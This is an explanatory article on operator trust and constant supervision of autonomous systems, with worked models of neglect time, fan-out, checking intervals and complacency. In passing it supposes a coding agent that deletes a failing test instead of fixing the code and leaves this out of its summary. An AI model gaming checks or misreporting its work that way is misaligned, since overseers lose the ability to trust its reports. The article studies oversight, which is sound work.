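# Operator trust in autonomous systems and the problem of constant supervision

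## What is the babysitting problem?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task for minutes, hours or days without a person directing each action. Examples include underwater survey vehicles, self-driving cars and AI agents (language-model systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks). The operator is the person responsible for the system while it runs, such as the user of an AI agent or a crew member on a survey ship. Operators often cannot tell what their system is doing or why, so they keep checking. When they supervise it so closely that its autonomy saves them little attention, they call the work babysitting. Researchers in human factors, the field concerned with how people and equipment work together, have studied this problem since the 1970s.

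### Three operators

An operator on a ship has sent an autonomous underwater vehicle, a robot with no cable, to map a stretch of seabed. Radio barely travels through seawater, so the ship and vehicle communicate by sound. Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs* reports that over tens of kilometres such a link typically carries a few hundred bits per second, and that it drops out in patches of water the sound does not reach. At 300 bits per second, a one-megabyte photograph would take more than seven hours to arrive. The operator gets short status messages, or sometimes nothing, and the survey data stay on the vehicle until the crew recovers it.

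Suppose the vehicle now breaks off its course and heads for the surface. This may be routine. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022) describes a vehicle that interrupts its transit, surfaces for a GPS fix, updates its position and carries on. It may also be a fault. The two can look alike from the ship, and an operator who guesses wrong either aborts a healthy mission or lets a faulty vehicle continue. The operator can't steer the vehicle by hand instead, because the link is too slow for close remote control (*A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications for Improved Command*, 2018). Better software has not removed these limits. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (2026) still lists low bandwidth, late or missing measurements and few chances to intervene during a mission first among the constraints.

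A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car during testing and takes over if it errs. The driver can see the road, but not how the car's software has classified a cyclist ahead or whether it already plans to stop. The driver usually learns of a mistake from its effect, such as the car failing to brake, and by then may have only a second or two to act. Looking at a phone for five seconds is nearly always harmless, but at 50 kilometres an hour the car travels about 70 metres in that time.

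A developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug can in principle see much of what it does, because its commands and edits appear in a log, but there may be hundreds of them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a short request leaves the agent to interpret the task, choose its actions and report on them. The summary that the developer reads at the end is therefore part of the delegated work. If the agent deleted a failing test instead of repairing the code, the summary may not mention it.

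All of these people take a risk when they look away, but the risk differs. The developer can usually restore a file but can't recall an email the agent has already sent. The safety driver may not get a chance to correct a mistake. The underwater operator has to look away, and so accepts the risk at launch. Each of them would like to know the machine's neglect time, which is how long they can leave it alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, but no display is likely to show it.

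### Supervisory control

The standard name for the operator's job is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine carries out the task. The engineer Thomas Sheridan did much to develop the idea, partly for undersea work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could control remote undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms with different amounts of automation. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains that the term is based on an analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back summaries of what happened. Its simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to reverse the doors as they close automatically.

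Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring the result, intervening when necessary and learning something for the next plan. The work becomes babysitting when monitoring displaces the other steps. Monitoring and small adjustments alternate at very short intervals, while lessons take much longer to affect planning. Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists diagnosis as a separate function, which is probably right for a hidden machine, since an operator has to work out what is wrong before intervening does any good.

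Monitoring is harder than the office analogy suggests because computers sit between the supervisor and the task. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, describes one computer that deals with the human and one or more others that run the task, typically with a time delay or a narrow channel between them. Everything the supervisor sees comes through the first computer. When nothing disturbs the task, a machine that corrects its actions against fresh sensor readings looks the same as one that executes its instructions without feedback. The supervisor may therefore not know which the machine is doing, as Sheridan and Hennessy note.

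The effect of an operator's inattention depends on what they authorise in advance. Under step-by-step approval, which engineers often call "human in the loop", the machine waits for consent before each action, so inattention causes delays. The alternative, often called "human on the loop", is for the operator to watch and intervene when necessary. The machine carries on unless someone stops it, so inattention lets errors through. A coding agent can run either way, but a car can't use step-by-step approval because nobody can approve each steering movement in traffic. Neither arrangement is possible for an underwater vehicle that is out of communication range.

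Requiring approval for every action limits fan-out, the number of machines one operator can run at once, because a person who must consent to each action of one agent has little time for another. It is also less safe than it seems. After many requests, a developer may start to click "yes" without reading, a habit called approval fatigue. The agent then has in practice the same freedom as one that never asks for approval, even though the record shows a human decision at every step.

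### Trust, and what operators do about it

Trust is the operator's expectation that the system will do what is needed when the outcome is uncertain. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation*, which draws on research about trust between people, adds that the operator must be vulnerable, with goals that depend on the system. Trustworthiness is how well the system does what is needed. Reliance is what the operator does, which may be to leave the system alone, accept its output, check it or take over.

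Lee and See warn against inferring an operator's trust in a machine from how much the operator relies on it. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour that also depends on workload, self-confidence and time pressure. An overworked operator may leave a machine unsupervised while trusting it very little. A pilot may trust the autopilot and still fly by hand because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

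Trust can also change when the machine has not. Sheridan includes reliability and robustness among the factors in trust, but also familiarity, understandability and the user's dependence on the machine. Months of use can therefore increase trust by making a system more familiar, even if it performs no better.

Sheridan and Hennessy gave the best description of babysitting more than forty years ago. They wrote that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy a system seems, regardless of how trustworthy it is. If the operator cannot tell that a sound system is sound, they spend a lot of extra time checking its low-level functions. Past some point, they prefer to do the whole job alone, and are in fact more efficient that way. Mittal and colleagues open their 2026 study with a nearly identical complaint, paraphrased from a Reddit post whose writer babysits most of an agent's actions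 and says the process takes several times longer than doing the work unaided.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's actual trustworthiness. A single overall level of trust is too crude for most machines. Lee and See also ask how specific trust is to particular functions and modes. A developer might sensibly let an agent rename variables unwatched but read every line of a change to the payment code. Trust in what a system does also differs from trust in what it reports about itself. Sheridan and Hennessy describe operators who ask both whether the emergency subsystem will work and whether the warning indicators are right.

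Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual terms for relying on a system too much or too little. Misuse is relying on a system more than it deserves. In a standard example, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is relying on a system less than it deserves, as when the operator of an underwater vehicle is surprised by its behaviour and interrupts a mission that was going well. How much reliance a system deserves depends on the alternative. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) defines disuse as failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would bring the larger gain or the smaller loss. By this standard, someone who would be right eight times in ten alone should rely on an aid that is right nine times in ten,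 but an expert might do better without it.

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 2 percent of the healthy checks. A thousand checks then produce one true alarm and about twenty false ones. An operator who learns from experience to ignore that alarm is being reasonable, but will miss the real fault. Many babysitting jobs probably began with what Parasuraman and Riley call "abuse", which is automating functions without due regard for the people who must work with the result, so that the operator's role is whatever the automation leaves over.

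### Seeing, understanding and being told why

To rely on a machine sensibly, an operator needs situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes its definition from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who in 1988 distinguished three levels:

1. perceiving the elements of the situation;
2. comprehending what they mean;
3. projecting what will happen to them in the near future.

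Operators can fail at any of these, and more data fixes only some of the failures. The underwater operator fails at perception because the messages do not arrive. A developer with a full log can perceive that the agent has changed a configuration file without understanding how the change affects the running service. The safety driver sees the cyclist and understands the danger, but cannot project how the car will respond, which the driver would need to know in time to brake.

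Transparency is the degree to which the operator can see the system's state, plans, reasoning and expected results. An explanation is an account of why the system made a particular decision. Writers use these terms inconsistently, and *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI* notes the lack of agreed definitions. The National Academies treat explainability as one component of transparency in a broad sense, but distinguish it from display transparency by timing. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of the system's actions, while explainability provides the logic behind an action or recommendation afterward.

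*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) presents MIRIAM, a chat interface for underwater vehicles that runs next to a mission display. The display provides transparency by showing the vehicle's predicted path, and the chat provides explanations when the operator asks, for instance, why the vehicle is spiralling upwards. In one example, the first reply offers two possible reasons with medium confidence, a GPS fix or a move to a safe depth, and a later reply gives the GPS fix as the reason. The operator can also ask why the vehicle is *not* taking a GPS fix and learn that the mission does not allow one on that leg.

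MIRIAM's reasons for a manoeuvre come from a decision tree that its developers derived from an expert's spoken commentary on recorded missions. MIRIAM checks this tree against the current mission's status and history. This lets the method work with any autonomy software, but it also means that a plausible reply could differ from what actually triggered the manoeuvre.

The National Academies committee judged that operators in fast-moving situations will decide mainly from the real-time display, and that explanations will chiefly improve their understanding for next time. A developer reviewing a finished change has time to read an explanation, but a safety driver cannot read a paragraph about object classification while the car approaches a crossing. Seeing more of a system also doesn't necessarily increase trust, as Sheridan and Hennessy already cautioned, and it ought to lower trust when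 the system is bad.

### The dilemma

Operators can waste a machine's autonomy by trusting it too little or miss its errors by trusting it too much. Constant supervision is a poor solution because it uses up the attention that autonomy should save. People also supervise unreliably, partly because of complacency, the tendency to check an automated system less often than its risks warrant.

A rough calculation shows where the difficulty sits. Let *p* be the chance that something has gone wrong since the operator last looked, *d* the chance that a look reveals it in time, *L* the loss that catching it would avert, and *c* the cost of looking. A check pays for itself when

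*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a coding agent has a *p* of 1 percent, a developer who checks its work would spot half the errors, and each missed error takes two hours to repair. A check saves 0.6 minutes on average, so a two-minute check wastes time. If the developer believes that *p* is 10 percent, they expect a check to save six minutes, so they check every time. This is disuse, though it feels like diligence to the developer. If *p* is actually 10 percent but the developer believes it is 1 percent, they skip two-minute checks that would save six minutes on average.

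Persuading operators to trust their machines more changes only their estimate of *p*, which helps if the estimate was too high and does harm if it was too low. Giving them a better view of the machine can lower *c* and raise *d*, and may also correct the estimate. The safety driver remains the hardest case. Because *L* includes somebody's life, looking is justified at practically every moment even when *p* is tiny, but *d* is likely to fall after hours without a problem.

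## Why does poor visibility force operators to check so often?

Poor visibility makes each look at a machine slower and less informative. It also leaves the operator to guess how long the machine can run unattended, and an operator who guesses too low checks earlier than necessary. Robotics researchers have studied these effects since the early 2000s, mostly with simulated robots. Older research on instrument panels addresses how often a supervisor should look.

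### Neglect time and attention demand

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) describes a simple robot that drives in whatever compass direction its user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. It moves at full speed just after an instruction, but the longer the user ignores it, the more likely it is to have stopped at an obstacle. Its average effectiveness over many trips therefore falls with the time since the user last attended to it. Olsen and Goodrich call this the neglect curve. The neglect time, NT, is how long the curve takes to fall to the lowest effectiveness the user will accept.

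Neglect time therefore depends on the robot, its task and its surroundings. Adding trees or setting a stricter threshold shortens it. Slowing the robot down lengthens neglect time because the robot takes longer to reach the next tree, but it also takes longer to reach its goal.

When the neglect time runs out, the user has to spend some interaction effort, IE, to get the robot working well again. Most of this effort is mental and hard to measure, but the arithmetic is easiest if IE is in minutes. The share of the user's time that one robot takes up is its robot attention demand:

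RAD = IE / (IE + NT).

The rest of the user's time, 1 − RAD, is free time. Fan-out is 1/RAD, which equals 1 + NT/IE. The 1 is the robot the user has just dealt with, and NT/IE is how many others they can deal with before the first one needs attention again. A car without automation has a neglect time close to zero, so its RAD is close to 1 and one person can drive only one car.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The machine is the same in every row.

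| Situation | NT | IE | RAD | Free time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator stays away for as long as the machine can cope | 9 min | 1 min | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| The operator distrusts it and looks after 1 minute | 1 min | 1 min | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| The operator still looks after 1 minute, but a clearer display cuts each look to 15 seconds | 1 min | 0.25 min | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |

Distrust reduces fan-out from 10 to 2. The clearer display raises it back to 5, even though the operator is just as distrustful. If the display also showed that the operator could safely go nine minutes without checking, the formula would give a fan-out of 37, but that number is not credible, for reasons explained below.

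The neglect time (NT) in the second and third rows is how long the operator waited, although the machine could have gone on for another eight minutes. Olsen and Goodrich met this difficulty when they tried to measure neglect time. One method is to put a robot in a random place with a random goal and time how long it makes progress. The result depends only on the robot and its surroundings. The other method is to watch people use the robot and time how long after each instruction they give another or the robot stops being effective. This fits real use better, but the result depends on the user, and users who distrust a robot intervene much sooner.

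Users sometimes intervene early because they see the problem better than the robot does, not because they distrust it. Some users rightly stepped in when they saw a robot driving into a dead end, although it was still doing well as measured by its speed towards the goal. Poor visibility also brings users back early. Olsen and Goodrich observe that when a robot's abilities are unclear, users ignore them, do the planning themselves and set more cautious goals, which lowers the neglect time even if nothing has gone wrong.

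A poor view also increases interaction effort (IE), which Olsen and Goodrich divide into choosing which robot to attend to, catching up with its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan as commands. Visibility matters most for catching up. A user who returns to a robot with only a front camera has to remember what is to its left, right and rear, or search for it again. An interface that keeps this information on the screen makes the search unnecessary. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that catching up limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

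Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, add that a robot's performance may keep falling while the operator catches up. The operator therefore has to return before performance reaches the threshold, and must return earlier if catching up takes longer. The researchers measured neglect curves by keeping 40 students away from a simulated robot for a set time with other work, such as arithmetic. After 30 seconds, robots following a list of waypoints were still working at about 40 percent of capacity. Robots that the students steered by joystick, or told only what to do at the next junction, had stopped or nearly stopped making progress.

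Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, measured how a worse view affects operators. Groups of eight people, each with 18 simulated robots, competed for cash prizes by racing to find ten targets in a maze. In one competition, Olsen and Wood lowered the screen resolution so that the maze no longer fitted on the display and people had to scroll. The most capable robots could still plan a route around nearby obstacles, but the average number active at once fell from 5.1 to 4.0. The calculated effort per interaction rose by 26 percent for these robots and by 46 percent for the simplest ones. Scrolling is a mild handicap compared with a slow acoustic link, so these figures probably understate the effect of a very poor view.

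### How long should an operator wait between looks?

Fan-out formulas take the operator's waiting time as given. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, asked how long the wait should be. His supervisor samples the input to a process, resets the controls using the best information available, and waits before sampling again. The paper gives a procedure for choosing the wait with the highest payoff, using Bayesian preposterior analysis, which means working out the value of information before collecting it. The supervisor lists the readings that a look might produce, finds the best action for each, and averages the payoffs according to how likely the readings are. The value of a look is the difference between this average and the expected payoff of acting without looking, so a look has no value if no possible reading would change what the supervisor does next.

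An operator who is babysitting mostly wants to know whether something has failed. A simpler calculation, which is an illustration and not from Sheridan's paper, covers that case. Suppose the operator looks every *T* hours, and each look costs *c* and reveals an existing failure with probability *d*. Failures arrive at a rate of λ per hour, and each costs *L* per hour while it goes unnoticed.

On average a failure begins halfway between two looks, so the next look comes *T*/2 later. That look may miss it. The operator needs 1/*d* looks on average to find the failure, which adds (1/*d* − 1) further intervals. The average delay is therefore *T*/2 + (1/*d* − 1)*T*, or *T*(1/*d* − 1/2), and the total cost per hour is

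*c*/*T* + λ*LT*(1/*d* − 1/2).

The first term is the cost of looking, which falls as the operator waits longer. The second is the cost of undetected failures, which rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(*c* / (λ*L*(1/*d* − 1/2))).

This assumes that failures are too rare to overlap and that every look has the same chance of finding one.

Suppose a developer sets a coding agent to work on a long job. Each check takes two minutes, the agent goes wrong once every ten hours on average, and each hour on the wrong track adds an hour of rework. If every check reveals any problem present, the developer should check every 49 minutes. If the log is so hard to read that a check reveals only half of the problems, 1/*d* − 1/2 rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and the best interval shrinks by a factor of √3, to 28 minutes. The developer then spends 4.2 minutes of every hour checking,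 up from 2.4, and also loses more time to rework, so the total time lost rises from 4.9 minutes an hour to 8.5.

When each look takes less time, it makes sense to look more often, but the total time spent looking falls. If every look still reveals the problem but takes 30 seconds, the best interval halves to about 24 minutes, and looking takes only 1.2 minutes an hour. Counting looks is therefore a bad way to measure babysitting, because an operator with a good display may check a machine more often and still have more time for other work.

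Under the rule for a single check, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, a low *d* made the check less worthwhile. This makes sense when an agent has already sent a damaging email, because a later check can't undo it and a check that would probably have missed the problem was hardly worth making. But if the agent is steadily building on a wrong assumption, any later check can still limit the damage, so poor visibility calls for more checks. When *d* is close to zero, though, the operator does better to stop checking and wait for the job to finish.

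Trust enters the formula through the operator's belief about λ. Someone who thinks failures are ten times as common as they are will look about 3.2 times as often as necessary, which raises the total cost 74 percent above the minimum. Small errors matter little, since looking twice as often as necessary adds only 25 percent. Halving *d* from 1 to 0.5 raises the minimum itself by 73 percent, so in this model a tenfold error in trust does about as much harm as a display that hides half of the failures. Correcting the operator's belief would fix the error in trust but not the display.

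People seem to look too often even when they have no machine to distrust. In Sheridan and Rouse's *Supervisory sampling and control* (1972), participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose when to sample it. Their score penalized both sampling and the squared error of their predictions. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when those were the best choice.

The engineer John Senders found something similar in the 1960s, in experiments that *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reviewed and repeated. Senders used a theorem from communications engineering, under which an observer needs at least 2*W* readings per second to reconstruct a signal whose fastest component has frequency *W*. Five students who watched four dials came fairly close to this rule. When another five watched six dials, including two very slow ones, they looked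 at the slow dials too often and the fast ones too rarely. The line Senders fitted to their glances implies a look at the slowest dial about every 5 seconds, when the theorem requires one every 17. The fastest dial got about half the required looks. One explanation is that people forget what a slow dial showed and have to look again. If so, a display that keeps the last reading and its time in view should save some looks.

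The same theorem shows that operators can look less often if they learn more from each look. An observer who can read a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only *W* readings per second, half as many as before. Eisma and colleagues tracked the eyes of 86 students watching six dials and found that the chance of a look depended on the pointer's angle and speed. A display that shows only "running", with no position or speed, gives the operator little basis for deciding when to look next.

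### Silence from an underwater vehicle

Ho, Pavlovic and colleagues (2011), in *Human Factors Issues When Operating Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, report that an autonomous underwater vehicle may transmit only a "heartbeat", a signal that it is still operating. Some vehicles also send their position, often tens of seconds late and not very accurately. An operator can tell from the heartbeat that the vehicle has lost power, but a vehicle surveying the wrong strip of seabed sends the same heartbeat as one surveying the right strip, so for that fault *d* is zero and listening to more heartbeats won't help.

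Ho and colleagues say that operators commonly doubt that such a vehicle will complete its mission, and that this low trust leads to closer supervision, more work and sometimes abandonment of the technology. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* describes how low trust can lead to needless interruptions. Modern missions are too complex for the operator to plan every waypoint in advance, so the vehicle does things the operator did not expect. With little or no information to explain this behaviour, the operator loses trust and may break off a mission that was going well. This account is plausible, but it rests on experience with the vehicles. Neither work counts how many missions operators interrupt or how many of those were going well, and Ho and colleagues note that few data exist on the size of any of these problems.

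Many interruptions that prove needless may have been reasonable given what the operator knew. Suppose that losing a vehicle costs 50 times as much as abandoning a day's survey, and that calling it back would save it. The operator should abort whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 2 percent. If 5 percent of unexplained ascents are due to such a fault, the operator should abort every time, even though 19 of every 20 aborts will interrupt a healthy mission. Telling this operator to trust the vehicle more would be bad advice. A short message that reliably showed whether the vehicle was ascending for a GPS fix or because of a leak would prevent those 19 interruptions.

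The best controlled evidence on supervising several of these vehicles comes from a simulator study, *Trust, Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in Multi-AUV Control*, in which 95 participants monitored a 30-minute survey based on field-trial data from a prototype system. They had to correct vehicles that drifted off course, a task meant to hold their attention, and search underwater images for anomalies. They also reported their trust and situation awareness from time to time. Trust stayed stable despite the intermittent errors. Holding participants' attention on the vehicles did not improve their situation awareness, which suggests that an operator can be busy with a machine and still not understand what it is doing.

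Participants in noisy surroundings responded to drift faster when a tone alerted them. Such an alert can replace many visual checks if it is usually right. Ho and colleagues report that sonar operators find software that flags possible mines more of a burden than a help, because it raises so many false alarms and they must check each one. The simulator study does not show how operators would behave on a real mission, where a vehicle may be out of contact for hours and can be lost through a mistake.

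### Why fan-out estimates are too high

Olsen and Wood found that neglect times measured without a user predicted much more neglect than they saw in practice. Videotapes showed users redirecting robots before they hit trouble and giving them short, easy goals because they did not trust them to solve small problems. Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, the average time a robot works before it stops making progress or gets a new command. Fan-out then equals activity time divided by interaction time. They couldn't measure interaction time directly, so they tested the equation by calculating it from activity time and fan-out. All three types of robot had the same interface, so the result should have been the same for each. The results agreed to within about 10 percent, even though fan-out ranged from 1.5 to 5.1. However, a designer can't know the activity time until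 people have used the system.

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) divide neglect time into how long a robot can work by itself and how long the human thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, the potential fan-out. The actual fan-out falls further below this limit as the gap between the human's estimate and the robot's ability grows. In the invented example above, the potential fan-out is 10 and the distrustful operator achieves 2. Perkins and colleagues found that their model was more accurate than the two most common older ones, which both overestimated fan-out.

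*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes the simulations the group built for this research. A player directs several robots that carry keys to locks in an escape room. In the first version, the player estimates at each interaction how long the robot will work alone. After leaving the robot, the player can't track it continuously, but sees a countdown and a projected path based on that estimate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports a further test in a less predictable setting, where the new model again did better. This is good evidence that both a machine's ability and the operator's guess about the machine matter. However, the evidence comes from simple simulated robots, and real operators rarely state a guess that could go into a formula.

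All of these models become less reliable when machines depend on each other. Crandall and colleagues used measurements from 13 people to predict how quickly another 24 would complete a search with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes and ranked the kinds of team almost correctly, but in complex mazes some teams finished much faster than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so people spread the robots out, waited for a goal to appear near one of them and ignored the rest. Dependence can also reduce fan-out, as it did when Olsen and Wood started all the robots in one corner and the robots got in each other's way.

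Another problem is that several machines may need help at once. With a neglect time of nine minutes and one-minute interactions, an operator can serve ten machines if their needs never overlap. If their needs arise at random with the same averages, a standard queueing formula gives an average of 1.7 machines idle while they wait for the operator, even though the operator has nothing to do 17 percent of the time. Waiting only wastes time for a robot in a maze, but it may be dangerous for a car in traffic.

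Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, analyse a case in which one operator supervises three self-driving cars that can handle ordinary roads but need remote control at roundabouts. The operator can control only one car at a time, so the cars have to be far enough apart that no two are in a roundabout together. If other traffic can push the cars closer together, the safe choice may be to send them one at a time, which removes the benefit of having several. If each car can pull over and wait for the operator, the problem becomes much easier. How many machines a person can supervise therefore depends partly on whether the machines can stop safely.

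The effort per machine also grows with the number of machines, because the operator has more of them to scan and more situations to remember. Olsen and Wood varied the speed of one type of robot and found that the calculated effort per interaction fell from 3.5 to 2.5 as fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6. In an experiment by Ruff and colleagues (2002), summarised by Ho and colleagues, people monitored one, two or four uncrewed aircraft. Situation awareness fell as the number rose, whether people flew the aircraft manually, approved each action or let the automation act unless they stopped it. Workload also rose, except in the last case. A fan-out calculated from one machine is therefore too high. If running many machines raised IE from 1 minute to 1.5 in the invented example, the fan-out would fall from 10 to 7.

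Group commands can avoid much of this growth in effort. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for directing robot swarms, notes that sending one command to many robots reduces the interaction time per robot and so increases fan-out. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that group commands are necessary for running large teams but make it harder to observe and direct individual machines. An operator who sends thirty robots to search a building with one command may have a fan-out of thirty without knowing which robot is stuck on the stairs.

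## Why are people bad at watching a machine that rarely fails?

Any rule for when to check a machine depends on the operator looking on time and noticing what is there, but people often do neither. Their attention fades during a long watch, and it shifts to other work when the machine seems to be working well. After months of watching, they may lose the skill and understanding they need to take over. Psychologists have mostly studied these failures separately, but they tend to occur together in an accident.

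### Attention that fades

In the Second World War, radar operators on British patrol aircraft tended to miss submarines late in their watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory with a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in one small step per second. People watched it for two hours and had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened only 12 times in the roughly 1,800 steps of each half hour. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and about a quarter or more in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

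Detection declines partly because watchers become more cautious. Someone who has learned that double steps are rare wants stronger evidence before pressing the key, so they miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms. Experimenters can measure this caution separately from the ability to tell double steps from single ones. That ability tends to decline when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a memory of the last.

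One theory is that people miss rare failures because watching is hard work that drains a limited supply of attention. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton instead propose that attentional capacity shrinks to fit a light workload, so an operator with little to do has less attention available when something happens. Rest should help if the operator's attention is drained, but an underloaded operator needs more to do.

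Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is impossible. That is hard to dispute, but designers need to know how much a watcher will miss. Mackworth's percentages can't be used to estimate this for a modern control room or a car, because his signals were faint and brief.

### Attention that moves elsewhere

Operators also miss failures that are easy to see. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work with a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, each person kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The person also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

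The automated routine caught a constant 88 percent or so of malfunctions for some participants and a constant 56 percent or so for others. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected only 33 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation varied detected 82 percent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

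When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly every failure, however reliable the automation was, so they were able to see the failures. They apparently stopped looking at the gauges often enough when they had two other tasks and the automation's reliability stayed constant.

This seems to conflict with Mackworth's result, since his participants also had only one task and still missed signals. Two differences between the tasks probably explain the conflict. A gauge that has moved out of range stays visible for a while, whereas a double step is over at once. Even the more reliable automation also failed about every five minutes, so participants with nothing else to do were regularly reminded to stay alert.

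Automation that fails every five minutes is a poor model of a machine that fails once a year, so Molloy and Parasuraman ran a study in 1996 in which the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. Many people who had other tasks to do missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it near the end of the session than near the beginning. Divided attention and fading attention therefore combine to make a single rare failure easier to miss. Operators on real shifts face both problems for much longer than half an hour.

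### The dispute over complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that we can't call an operator complacent without knowing how often the operator should have checked the machine. Missing a failure doesn't prove complacency, because a person with several tasks can't look at everything all the time, and even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures.

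An example with invented numbers shows how serious the objection is. Suppose a failed gauge stays out of range for ten seconds, and the other tasks are so demanding that the best plan is to check the gauges every 30 seconds. An operator who follows this plan exactly will catch one failure in three, the same rate as the supposedly complacent group.

Operators should also check a more reliable machine less often. Under the square-root rule for the best checking interval, if failures become 100 times rarer, the operator should wait ten times as long between checks. An ideal operator will then take ten times as long, on average, to notice a failure, even though the total loss from unnoticed failures falls to a tenth. An investigator who sees only the failure that caused an accident could easily mistake the long delay in noticing it for negligence.

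*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides a standard for monitoring in a flight simulation of this kind by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. But their efficiency improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have reduced it. In this model, the best sampling plan is the same however reliable the automation is. That conflicts with the square-root rule and presumably depends on the penalties the model assigns, so whether someone counts as complacent can depend on the standard used.

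Defenders of the concept can point to the groups with varying automation. They had the same three tasks and still caught 82 percent of the failures, so the workload did not force the groups with constant automation to miss two thirds of them. The number of failures can't explain the gap either, because the constant groups included both good and poor automation, and their average reliability was about the same as that of the varying groups. Unless catching the extra failures made the varying groups do much worse on the other tasks, the constant groups were checking the automation too rarely.

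Later experimenters avoided the problem by choosing tasks with an obvious standard for how much checking is enough. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin gave people a computer aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. Verifying each diagnosis required opening certain readings, and the group counted how many of them people opened. Someone who accepts a diagnosis after opening half of those readings has checked too little to know whether it is right. The count measures incomplete checking directly, whether or not the diagnosis is wrong, but it does not show that complete checking would have been worth the time.

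Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that "complacency" replaces one label with another without breaking the behaviour down into things researchers can measure. They also consider the concept impossible to falsify and too easy to apply to situations it was never meant for. Dekker later criticised "situation awareness" on similar grounds, and objected that investigators and courts now accuse practitioners of "losing" it. The psychologist John Flach had already warned of a circular argument, in which people are said to miss a danger because they lost situation awareness, and missing the danger is taken as evidence that they lost it.

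Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to Dekker in 2008 that researchers can measure situation awareness, workload and trust separately from performance. For example, an experimenter can freeze a simulation before anything has gone wrong and ask what the operator knows. *Broken components versus broken systems*, also a reply to Dekker, argues that systems rather than people lose situation awareness, so an investigator should ask how information moved among the crew and their equipment.

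Experimenters can measure complacency in the laboratory by recording operators' eye movements, which readings they open, or how they answer questions. These measures are little help when an investigator has only a missed warning and a dead or frightened operator. Calling the operator "complacent" then adds nothing to saying that they did not notice the warning, and it can make a design fault look like a fault of character.

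### Skill and understanding that fade

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people the parts that nobody could automate. One of these is monitoring, where a person must judge whether the machine is working correctly even though designers installed it because it does the job better. Another is taking over in abnormal conditions. These demand the most skill, but automation has removed the routine work that would have kept the operator in practice.

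To take over, an operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system may have only seconds to do the same.

Operators can be slow to take over when an automated system fails, a problem researchers call out-of-the-loop performance. In an experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995), students made navigation decisions for a car trip with an expert system whose help ranged from none to full automation. When the system broke down, those who had used full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had taken in the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well, which is why an operator can see every reading on the screen and still respond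 slowly.

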